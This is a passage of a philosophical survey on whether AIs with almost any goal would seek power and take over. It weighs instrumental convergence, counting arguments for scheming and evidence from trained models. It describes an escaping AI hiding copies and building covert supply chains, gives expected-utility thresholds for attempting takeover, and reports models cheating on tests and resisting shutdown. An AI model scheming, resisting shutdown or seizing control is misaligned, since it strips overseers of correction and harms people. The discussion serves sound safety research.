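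They also disagree about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's model allows small-world decisions, in which staying idle can have the same result as being destroyed. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, staying idle and being destroyed are different histories, and an agent might strongly prefer one of them. A surviving agent then can no longer choose the same lottery over outcomes that its destruction would have produced.

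If we put histories like Gallow's into Tarsney's framework, no act can offer more power than another by inclusion or interiority. Permuted interiority also fails, because each act rules out every history that contains the other. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it guarantees at most weak convergence. Tarsney recognises that an agent with preferences about its own acts might dislike seeking power, which would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so Tarsney thinks the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

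Which model is better depends on the AI. An AI that wants only paperclips is indifferent between lying idle and being destroyed if the number of paperclips is the same, so Tarsney's outcomes describe its goal well. If an AI also cares how it gets its paperclips, describing its goal takes something closer to Gallow's histories. But Gallow's assumption of independence would be wrong for both AIs.

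## From a useful subgoal to a catastrophic pursuit of power

An AI that cares how it gets its paperclips could find power useful and still decide not to take it. The takeover argument requires that AIs with nearly any goal would decide to take it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: power is useful for many goals, many agents would pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The second and third claims are each stronger than the one before and need an extra premise.

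### Useful but not pursued

Gallow would find many aims easier to achieve with a billion dollars, but is not trying to become a billionaire, because it would take more time than Gallow thinks it is worth and would probably fail. So something can be valuable to have but not rational to pursue. Gallow warns that "the AI will be incentivised to get resources" can mean either that the AI would benefit from having resources or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. People defend the first claim, which is easier to establish, and then draw conclusions that need the second. Even having more options can be a drawback, because choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent whoever has them.

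An agent may leave something useful alone because of its other values, as well as because of the time it would take or the risk of failure. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The money would be useful, but Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others, and would occasionally compromise on these values but not abandon them for a large gain. To get from the claim that power is a useful subgoal to the claim that an AI would pursue it catastrophically, we therefore have to assume that the AI has no other goals that would hold it back.

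Bostrom's definition of convergence refers to "the agent's goal", in the singular. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that survival can serve one of them while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. We can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals, how much weight each has and how the agent settles conflicts between them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly criticizes takeover scenarios because they tend to feature an AI with a single overriding goal. It also argues that an AI obsessed with one goal would be useful only in a very small niche.

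### Pursued but not to the point of catastrophe

Most people pursue some power. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people would fail if they tried, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

The third claim doesn't follow just from the AI being misaligned, meaning that its goals are not quite what people would want. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Thorstad describes two more serious kinds of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI sees much less wrong with disempowering people than it should. In "rapid swamping", the AI may care about people, but it can achieve so much of something else that the gain outweighs this concern.

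Suppose an AI values the loss of human control at −1,000 and the use of each additional star's energy at +1. On Earth, it would behave as though nothing could justify a takeover. But it would favour a takeover that gave it access to 1,001 stars, and our galaxy has at least 100 billion. If the value it placed on stars instead levelled off at a total of 500, no number of stars would outweigh the loss of human control.

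Thorstad similarly argues that an AI might resist being switched off during a harmless task but not while its actions are leading to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would interfere with many final goals. Evidence that AIs with many goals would avoid shutdown in ordinary situations is therefore not enough to establish the third claim.

### Compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions even the first claim by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison.

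Sharadin tries three answers on Artie, who wants a job at Princeton:

- *More likely than if Artie did nothing.* Suppose Artie will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
- *More likely than if Artie didn't do this particular thing.* Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would secure the job, and Artie will write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees success without making it any more likely.
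- *More likely than it was just before.* Artie now has the job and wants tenure. The chance is about 91%, because Artie will probably publish regularly. Publishing only now and then would give a 75% chance, so it would count as working against the goal, although never publishing would leave a chance of only 0.1%.

Sharadin's solution, developed in earlier work with Dellsén, is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Occasional publishing promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

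In response to Bostrom's argument, Sharadin accepts that for almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than acquiring none. Sharadin doesn't find this alarming, because an AI will rarely have only those two options, and compares it to saying that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people when this only means that he would do better by eating people than by eating poison. It would be alarming if extreme amounts were better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

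Sharadin suggests that we could even give every AI a basic income, so that it would never have to choose between extreme resources and none. That might satisfy an AI that wants gum, but an AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible would spend the income on computers and still want more. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most AIs would have such open-ended goals, and that even an AI that did might be better off pursuing moderate resources, because pursuing extreme ones is harder and can fail more disastrously.

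The second reply is correct for goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. But an AI that wants as many digits as possible never finishes, so we have to compare how many digits it can expect from each plan. A risky plan can be better than a safe one if success would bring enough extra digits.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. Counting another grain of sand does this for an agent that wants to count them all, but buying a computer doesn't. On this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes few goals. But the account also seems to leave out most ordinary subgoals, such as buying a plane ticket to visit a sister, because having the ticket doesn't bring the world closer to one in which the traveller is with her. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on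 probability.

### When a takeover is worth attempting

The comparison that matters for a takeover is with whatever else the AI could do. Let C be the utility it expects from continuing to cooperate, S its utility if a takeover succeeds and F its utility if one fails. If the chance of success is p and the AI prefers success to failure, it does better by attempting a takeover when pS + (1 − p)F > C, which means

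p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose cooperating would produce a million paperclips, a successful takeover would produce a trillion, and a failed one would produce none. Three AIs that all like paperclips can then need very different chances of success:

- The first values every paperclip equally. It attempts a takeover if its chance of success is better than one in a million.
- The second always wants more, but each paperclip matters less to it than the one before. If its utility from n paperclips is n/(n + 1,000,000), cooperating is worth 0.5 and a successful takeover is worth almost 1, so it needs a chance of about 50%.
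- The third wants a million paperclips and no more. If cooperating is certain to produce them, it has no reason to take over. If cooperating has only a 95% chance of producing them and a successful takeover would guarantee them, it needs a chance above 95%.

The first two AIs have open-ended goals, but the second is much less willing to gamble. The third AI's limited goal protects well against a takeover while the attempt is risky, but much less well if the AI is almost certain to win. This fits Tarsney's expectation that convergence will be more predictive for AIs that are close to absolute power.

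The AI's time horizon also matters, because a takeover whose benefits arrive in ten years doesn't help with a goal that ends this afternoon. Concern for human welfare lowers S, since the AI would count the harm to people as part of the result. A strict rule against certain means excludes the takeover however large S is. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. Under that assumption, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent people from pressing it. An agent with a rule against interfering would care, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

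### One plot and six goals

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list things an escaping superintelligence might do. It could hide copies of itself, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It could build its own supply chains by hiring people who don't know about each other to do small tasks that look innocent. It could also remove people's ability to interfere.

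Let us keep this plot fixed and change only the goal. Suppose the plot takes a year and has a 90% chance of success, and the operators will delete the AI if it fails. If the AI doesn't try, it goes on working under supervision.

| The AI's goal | Hides copies? | Builds supply chains? | Takes control from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, with no time limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is very cautious |
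| A quart of milk as soon as possible | No | No | No |
| The highest possible score on Friday's test | Only if it fears shutdown before Friday | No | No, but it might take over the grading computer |
| Many different desires, some of them open-ended | Probably | Probably | Depends on their weights |
| Unlimited paperclips, with a strict rule against seizing control | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | No |
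| Human flourishing | Only if it distrusts its operators | Perhaps | Depends on what flourishing includes |

Even the AI in the milk case has some reason to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* contains an answer to Gallow that doesn't depend on random desires. If a goal takes any time to achieve, being shut down before the end sets it back. An AI that is ten minutes from the shop therefore has a reason to stay on for those ten minutes. It might ignore a call from its operators, but a year-long plan to prevent all future calls would delay the milk by a year.

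What the AI has to do in the test case depends on its exact goal. Cheating is enough if the goal is a high score on Friday. But if the goal is for the score to stay on record forever, the AI has to account for anyone who might ever correct the record, and its situation becomes more like that of the unlimited paperclip maker.

A strict rule can fail because of how it is worded. If it forbids the AI only from seizing control itself, the AI might build a second AI that doesn't have the rule. If it forbids anything that could possibly lead to control over people, the AI might be unable to do anything, since almost every action has some tiny chance of leading to that. The rule in the table has to avoid both problems.

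The goal of human flourishing is less obviously dangerous. An AI that took flourishing to mean health and happiness might conclude that people would be better off if it made their decisions for them. They would survive but permanently lose control. If the AI instead thought that people couldn't flourish without governing themselves, taking permanent control from them would defeat its purpose.

So the first part of the plot works for more goals than the last part. The likelihood of a takeover also depends on how likely each goal is, which the table leaves out.

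### Would the AI keep its goal?

A plan that takes a year also requires the AI to keep its goal for a year. Bostrom and Omohundro expected it to do so because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it continues to have. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-end rationality, which requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. Whether they have good reasons for those goals is a separate question. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate means-end rationality by not pursuing it afterwards.

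In the online discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, where Southan defended the paper, one reader adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Suppose she paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't paint. On the view Southan and colleagues defend, she was not irrational on either day.

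The reader replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that she had to keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail to achieve it while the agent still has it, because the failure comes later, after the agent has dropped the goal. But as the reader pointed out, irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and Marian could have failed to take them on the first day even though the wall wasn't left unfinished until the second.

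The reader's reply seems right for any agent that judges the future by its present goal. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, or make 100 today and then switch to wanting cakes, of which it can make 200 a day:

| How the AI judges the future | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 1,000 | 100 |
| By whatever goal it has each day | 1,000 | 1,900 |

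Unlike the first kind of AI, which keeps its goal, the second kind switches goals. Another participant noted that the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals. Such an AI doesn't seem useful or likely to take over.

Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. A participant suggested that AIs may well judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do, current AIs seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it assumes a superintelligence won't be completely alien. The case for goal preservation can therefore be defended against the timing problem, but only by assuming something about the kind of agent people will build.

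### Why a takeover might still be likely

Defenders of the takeover argument can accept that many goals would not lead to a takeover on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many strange desires, and one open-ended desire might be enough to make it want the whole universe. If each desire independently has a 1% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 100 desires has a 63% chance of having at least one open-ended desire, and an AI with 1,000 is almost certain to have one.

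The same arithmetic applies to desires that would prevent a takeover. If each desire also has a 1% chance of being a strong objection to harming people, an AI with 1,000 desires almost certainly has such an objection. Defenders can reply that protective desires are less likely, because a great many desires could be for more of something, while a protective desire has to be about people and represent them correctly. If only one desire in 10,000 does that, an AI with 1,000 desires has about a 10% chance of having one. Takeover would then be a serious danger for AIs with many desires. But the rate depends on where the desires come from, and an AI that learned its desires from people might have far more that concern them.

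Another reply is that a superintelligence could take over and get resources with so little effort and risk that Gallow's reasons for not becoming a billionaire wouldn't apply. Gallow answers that "a cost is something you don't want", so anyone who says the costs would be low is already assuming something about the AI's desires.

Gallow's answer works better for some drawbacks than for others. Greater ability reduces the time a plan takes and the chance that it fails, which matter for most goals that need a plan. But it doesn't make a broken promise or a death matter less to an AI that cares about them. Thorstad's bank robber was already certain to get away with the robbery, and superintelligence can't give an AI much more than that certainty.

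Rory Svarc, responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's work on how humanity might survive AI, observed that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. The three reply that peace between countries depends partly on each being able to hurt the other, and that people may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AIs. They add that they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think even countries might cause extinction. They accept that a country, or an AI, might want power and still care somewhat about everyone else.

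An AI that cooperates may also not be left alone. Cappelen and colleagues describe conditions in which people constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. This lowers C, the value of cooperating. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one 0. If cooperating is worth 80, attempting a takeover is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the AI expects to be replaced next month and cooperating is worth only 5, a chance above 5% is enough. This can apply even to AIs with quite modest goals, as long as those goals take more than a month to achieve. Developers could therefore reduce the danger to some extent by treating their AIs better.

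However, an AI that feared replacement might only want to escape and hide somewhere remote, which wouldn't disempower anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer with their point that, wherever the AI hides, it isn't safe while people can still build a rival. This is probably their best argument for the third claim. Having several superintelligences wouldn't necessarily help, because once they had agreed to share the universe, they would have a common interest in keeping out newcomers. The pressure to act early would make a takeover attempt more likely, but also more likely to fail.

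This argument applies to any AI whose plans a rival could ruin, so it covers many long-term goals. It doesn't apply to the AI fetching milk. An AI with a strict rule against seizing control would have to look for another way to deal with rivals. An AI that wanted people to flourish might try to persuade them not to build a dangerous competitor.

A takeover doesn't have to be likely to be worth worrying about. Cappelen and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities: that an AI will seek power and self-preservation at some point, that people will treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. With illustrative values of 60%, 40% and 20%, the result is about 5%. They say that convergence is one of several reasons to expect trouble, so for their purposes it only has to take a few percentage points off the chance that people will succeed in giving powerful AIs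 the right goals.

That is enough to justify precautions, but it leaves open whether every goal carries a 5% risk or a few goals carry nearly all the risk.

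## From possible goals to the goals that training produces

To find out whether a few goals account for nearly all the risk, and how likely an AI is to have one of them, we need to know where its goals come from. We can't infer which goals a real AI will have from how many harmful goals are possible, because training selects among the possible goals. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training only to gain power later, illustrates this with an example first suggested by Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging car parts don't make a car, but car factories still work because they don't arrange the parts at random. Premise 2, that we cannot say which goal an AI has, therefore depends on how accurately training selects goals.

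### Two versions of the counting argument

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a little at a time so that it scores better. Suppose they reward an AI for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith considers four kinds of AI that could score well:

- One wants gold coins.
- One wants something that almost always comes with them in training, such as round gold objects.
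- One wants the reward itself.
- One is a "schemer". It has some other, long-term goal, and collects coins so that training won't change that goal before it has a chance to gain power.

The first three kinds of AI each need a fairly specific goal. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because playing along in training would help it achieve any of them. So there seem to be far more possible schemers than other AIs that score well. The instrumental convergence thesis explains both why an AI with almost any long-term goal would be dangerous later and why it would do well in training.

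The "strict" counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer simply because there are more possible schemers than other AIs that score well. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any particular AI that scores well, when training might favour one kind over another. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob likes Chinese, Mexican or Thai food, counting the restaurants of each kind in his area tells us only a little about where he had dinner.

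Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". If the strict argument worked, a schemer would be almost certain, whereas the hazy one suggests only that the probability is too large to ignore.

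### Why don't neural networks just memorise?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks don't work. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the right rule, so a counting argument implies that networks should nearly always overfit.

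Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that agree with all 992 examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. A function chosen at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks learn to solve the new problems. Wider networks can represent even more of the functions that fit the examples and fail on new problems, yet they usually generalise better.

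Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside their training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but close to chance (50%) on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though there were bad solutions nearby.

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives conflicting answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. They think the hazy version relies on it too, since "lots of ways" is also a count. They put the probability that schemers will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

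The addition example isn't enough to support that figure. It shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training will produce, but a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it is bad. Belrose and Pope briefly offer other evidence. Scheming seems to require long chains of if-then reasoning, which they think would be hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallow networks. This argument is weaker for language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They also note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

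### What should we count?

Carlsmith replied by extending the example of Bob. Suppose his city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We then learn that last week he could have gone to any of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but a Chinese restaurant still seems a reasonable guess for his dinner. Carlsmith thinks it was likewise reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tried training large networks. The fact that they don't overfit is evidence against schemers only if whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from scheming.

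A common proposal is that training favours simple functions. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, explained this bias by counting networks instead of functions. A simple function uses few of a network's parameters, and the rest can take any values, so a great many networks compute it.

The addition problem shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a long string of random bits describes a network, and 500 of those bits are enough to specify addition. A fraction 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of all strings would then produce a network that adds. A string that lists an unrelated answer for each problem would match the 992 training examples only by luck, with a far smaller probability of about 2⁻¹⁴¹⁷³. A rule that adds correctly except in certain cases needs extra bits for the exceptions, so it is rarer too. By this count, most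 of the networks that fit the examples can add.

This answers the objection about overfitting, but the argument now depends mostly on simplicity. One participant asked what counting still contributes. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its chance of landing heads are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 60%.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that the two ways of reasoning agree. In his example, an AI has a slot for its goal. Specifying an AI whose slot contains "helpfulness" takes a longer description than specifying one whose slot contains whatever random bits happened to be there. If specifying helpfulness takes 30 bits, random bits will match it about once in a billion times. If training instead produced the simplest possible goal, the goal would be something like "blackness", which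 would be no better for us.

More importantly, Byrnes argues that training examples don't correct an AI's goal the way they correct its arithmetic. A network with the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, and training then changes the rule. A schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is, so every long-term goal fits the training data. But this argument applies only if the AI already understands its situation and plans well enough to scheme. Byrnes accepts that simple game-playing AIs couldn't scheme, and is unsure whether this is a good way to think about today's best language models. If such scheming weren't possible, Byrnes would consider counting arguments negligible evidence.

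It is also doubtful that an AI would have a separate slot for its goal. Belrose and Pope argue that training a whole network for a task usually works better than building it from separate, reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect a goal that training could change without changing everything else. A part that scores plans also wouldn't necessarily act as the AI's goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system searched through enough plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. But it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the second network learned to recognise ordinary safe plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give the blackmail plan an extreme score.

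Carlsmith answered that people's goals do explain what they do, as when someone buys a flight because they want to be in New York. If AIs plan like this, we can ask what goals they have without assuming they have a goal slot. Belrose and Pope have since said they didn't mean to deny that some AIs will have goals in this ordinary sense. So the disagreement is mainly about how training shapes those goals, which can't be settled by counting possible goals.

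Other critics of the essay pointed out that people spent years learning how to prevent overfitting. When a network learns the wrong thing, its developers often collect more varied data and try again. Someone who expected the early attempts to fail might well have been right, and developers may not notice a schemer in time to try again. Trial and error can't fully explain why networks avoid overfitting, since making a network wider usually improves generalisation by itself. But the point about second attempts is good and doesn't depend on counting anything.

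The exchange continued in 2026, when a defender of counting arguments claimed that almost no way of weighting possible minds gives friendly ones a large share. A critic called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The defender added that we could make friendly minds likely only by building a lot of specific information into the weighting. The critic answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Training puts a lot of specific information into an AI, but neither side could say whether it is enough to make a friendly one likely.

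### How easily could an agent's values have been different?

Thorstad makes a related objection to the theorems that count permutations. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would much rather rob her. The two sets of values count equally in a permutation argument, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have had the second, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

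Adding more options doesn't change this. If we add blackmailing the old lady at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are 24 permutations, and 18 of them make some crime the favourite. With another hundred crimes, the proportion would rise to 99%, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one. In the same way, an AI that would rather shut down than harm people need not be lucky to have that preference, even if most permutations of its values would make it stay on. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence could acquire such a preference even if its training data and moral learning were far from perfect.

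The example is a strong reason not to treat the share of permutations as a probability, but a weaker reason for optimism. Thorstad's values are stable because a lot in human nature and upbringing pushes people away from robbing old ladies, and we would have to show that training pushes AIs in a similar direction. An AI might also learn what people consider wrong without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

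### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Researchers have seen training produce unintended results in two ways. In reward misspecification, developers reward something other than what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the AI learns a different goal that matches it only during training.

The classic examples, from 2017 to 2022, are mostly games and simple simulations, and Thorstad recounts several. In two of them, the developers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over. In a third example, the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. It was rewarded for opening chests but learned to value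 the keys as well, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent then learned to go for the coin, even though a vast number of strange goals were also consistent with that mix of training levels.

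Thorstad argues that such failures are weak evidence about language models, which have far more knowledge of what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

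However, a good answer to a question is only weak evidence of how a model will behave while working on a task. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists cases from 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. An update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". These cases show that broad knowledge of human values doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though not that any of the models had a goal of taking over the world.

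An AI would probably need a goal that reaches well beyond its training to have a reason to take over. *Scheming AIs* points out that no training process on Earth can directly reward an AI for caring about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. An AI that gave up reward now for the sake of those galaxies would score worse, unless it was scheming. Carlsmith therefore considers the idea that an AI would happen to acquire such an ambitious long-term goal one of the weaker parts of the usual story.

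But developers do want AIs to care about some things that happen after training ends. A company might want an AI to increase its profits over the next year. An AI should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Carlsmith worries that developers trying to instil goals like these could instil more ambitious ones by mistake. Ngo and colleagues add that training could then strengthen the wrong goal. If an AI with the wrong goal behaves well because it expects a penalty for misbehaving, it gets a high reward, which reinforces that goal.

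### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the power-seeking theorems. They start from all possible reward functions and keep only those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, these "training-compatible" goals include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or stay on. During training, it never visited the states it can reach from there, so we can permute their rewards and still have a goal that fits the training data.

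Suppose that in the new situation the agent can shut down or go to any of three places and stay there forever. The rewards for the four options are 100, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If it stays on, it collects its chosen place's reward at every step, which at a discount rate of 0.9 is worth ten times a single reward. It therefore shuts down only in the 6 of 24 permutations where shutdown has the reward of 100, and stays on in the other 18. More generally, if there are n suitable states that a sufficiently patient agent can keep returning to, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted goals.

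So good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out an agent that resists shutdown somewhere new. But Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on a strong assumption, which they state openly, that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Training then has no bearing on the rewards of the states the agent can still reach, so those rewards can be permuted as in the earlier theorems. If we could infer something about the new states from training, for instance because they resembled old ones, many of the permutations might no longer be plausible.

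They also assume that the agent's goal is a random choice from the goals compatible with its training. A random choice among all functions that fit the 992 addition problems would give a network that can't add, so we have reason to doubt that training chooses goals at random.

Turner raised a similar objection, using a network that guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the researchers moved it, the network tended to head for that corner and sometimes went for the cheese. Turner had predicted roughly this by asking what training had reinforced, whereas most reward functions that fit the training data would have sent the mouse somewhere arbitrary. Krakovna agreed that the set of reward functions that fit the training data can't in general be used to predict what a network will do in new situations, but maintained that it can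 still help predict power-seeking, which would be useful for many different goals. That defence works only if power-seeking would be useful for the goals that training produces.

### Human-like characters or strange by-products

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences as by-products. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and would most likely end up with many such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to something else entirely if the AI became much smarter or gained more control over its surroundings.

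Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people are eager to donate to sperm or egg banks, which would let them have hundreds. In an informal online poll, the two asked people to imagine paying $1 for a million children around the world to be born, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. Genetically, this would be equivalent to having tens of thousands of children of their own. About 49% of more than 1,500 people said no, though Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.

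A language model's motives may instead come mainly from a human-like character, or persona. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, so it learns to write like many kinds of people. Further training then gets it to write consistently as one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, the AI wants roughly what that character would want.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives some reasons to expect human-like motives, but doesn't go as far as the persona account. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to make it honest and helpful. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make people care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A model that already has the concept of honesty is more likely to end up caring about honesty,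 though it can also understand honesty without caring about it.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, also appeals to evolution, but to argue against Yudkowsky. Creationists calculate how unlikely it is that a working protein would form all at once, but they ignore selection and the fact that working proteins often resemble each other. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is much easier than making either from nothing. Developers similarly start from human data and earlier AIs, and Gyges thinks Yudkowsky ignores this when he talks about the vast space of possible minds.

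Evolution is better evidence for Gyges's claim about proteins than for a claim about goals, because it produced proteins that work but also people who don't much want what it selected for. Breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training, since breeders choose which traits to select and can adjust their choices along the way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if friendly, intelligent people carefully bred humans for friendliness, the process might keep working until the descendants were far more capable than anyone alive today. Developers have even more control over training than breeders have over animals, but they also hope to increase an AI's abilities much faster.

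Most of the bad behaviour in language models so far looks human. People also fake tests, flatter others and praise Hitler, and they write about these things. Carlsmith notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful, preventing harm, finishing a task or playing a role. Some may also have valued survival or power for its own sake. Carlsmith knows of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal. Carlsmith also complains that people treat the misbehaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier.

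This favours the persona account a little, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to act friendly in circumstances like those of their training. The two accounts differ most about what a far more capable AI would do in very unfamiliar circumstances, where we have the least evidence. Carlsmith finds it plausible that current models' motives would look quite alien if we really understood them.

If the persona account is right, we can say a good deal about an AI's goals, and whether it would seize power depends heavily on which character it has. Human writing contains many people who would refuse to seize power, as well as tyrants and fictional robots who want it for its own sake. Anyone predicting a takeover would then have to explain how an AI trained to be a helpful assistant came to resemble the tyrants and robots.

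If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it is reasonable not to name the goal, because nobody could list thousands of strange desires in advance. But that doesn't show that any of the desires are open-ended, or that none of them would be strong enough to keep the AI from taking over. For example, the AI that painted the barn might want the whole universe brightly coloured, but it could satisfy a desire to move its arm smoothly with the resources it already had.

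Strange motives can also be safe. Carlsmith compares them to an image classifier that recognises cats in an unhuman way. Some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person will fool the classifier, but it can still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, an AI might refuse every chance to seize power for reasons that make little sense to us. Carlsmith thinks this could work, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs that are smarter than we are.

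Being unsure which of the two accounts is right doesn't imply that the AI might have almost any goal. Suppose someone thinks each account is 50% likely, and that the probability of a takeover is 2% if the AI has a human-like character and 60% if its motives are strange by-products. Their overall probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 31%, and nearly all of it comes from the by-product account. Evidence about which account is right could therefore move their estimate close to 2% or close to 60%, even if they never learned exactly what the AI wanted.

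## Experiments that vary or remove the AI's goal

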